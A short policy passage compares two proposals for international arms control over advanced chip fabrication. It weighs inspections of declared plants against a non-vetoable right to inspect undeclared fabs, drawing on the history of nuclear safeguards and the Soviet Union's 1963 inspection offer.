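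Friedman would begin arms control with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. He considers advanced chip production easier to observe than ordinary software development. His approach is more realistic than a global bargain within three years, but it has a serious weakness for detecting undeclared fabs, because the easiest inspections to negotiate are visits to declared plants, which reveal little about hidden ones. Nuclear safeguards also focused on declared sites first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but governments did not agree on the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors detect undeclared activities, until 1997.

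Baker suggests starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers are broad enough for states to close the gaps quickly once they have the will. For fabs, the first agreement could include a right to inspect undeclared sites without any party being able to veto the inspection, even if it allowed only three visits a year, the number the Soviet Union offered in 1963. The parties could raise the number later without negotiating the principle during a crisis.
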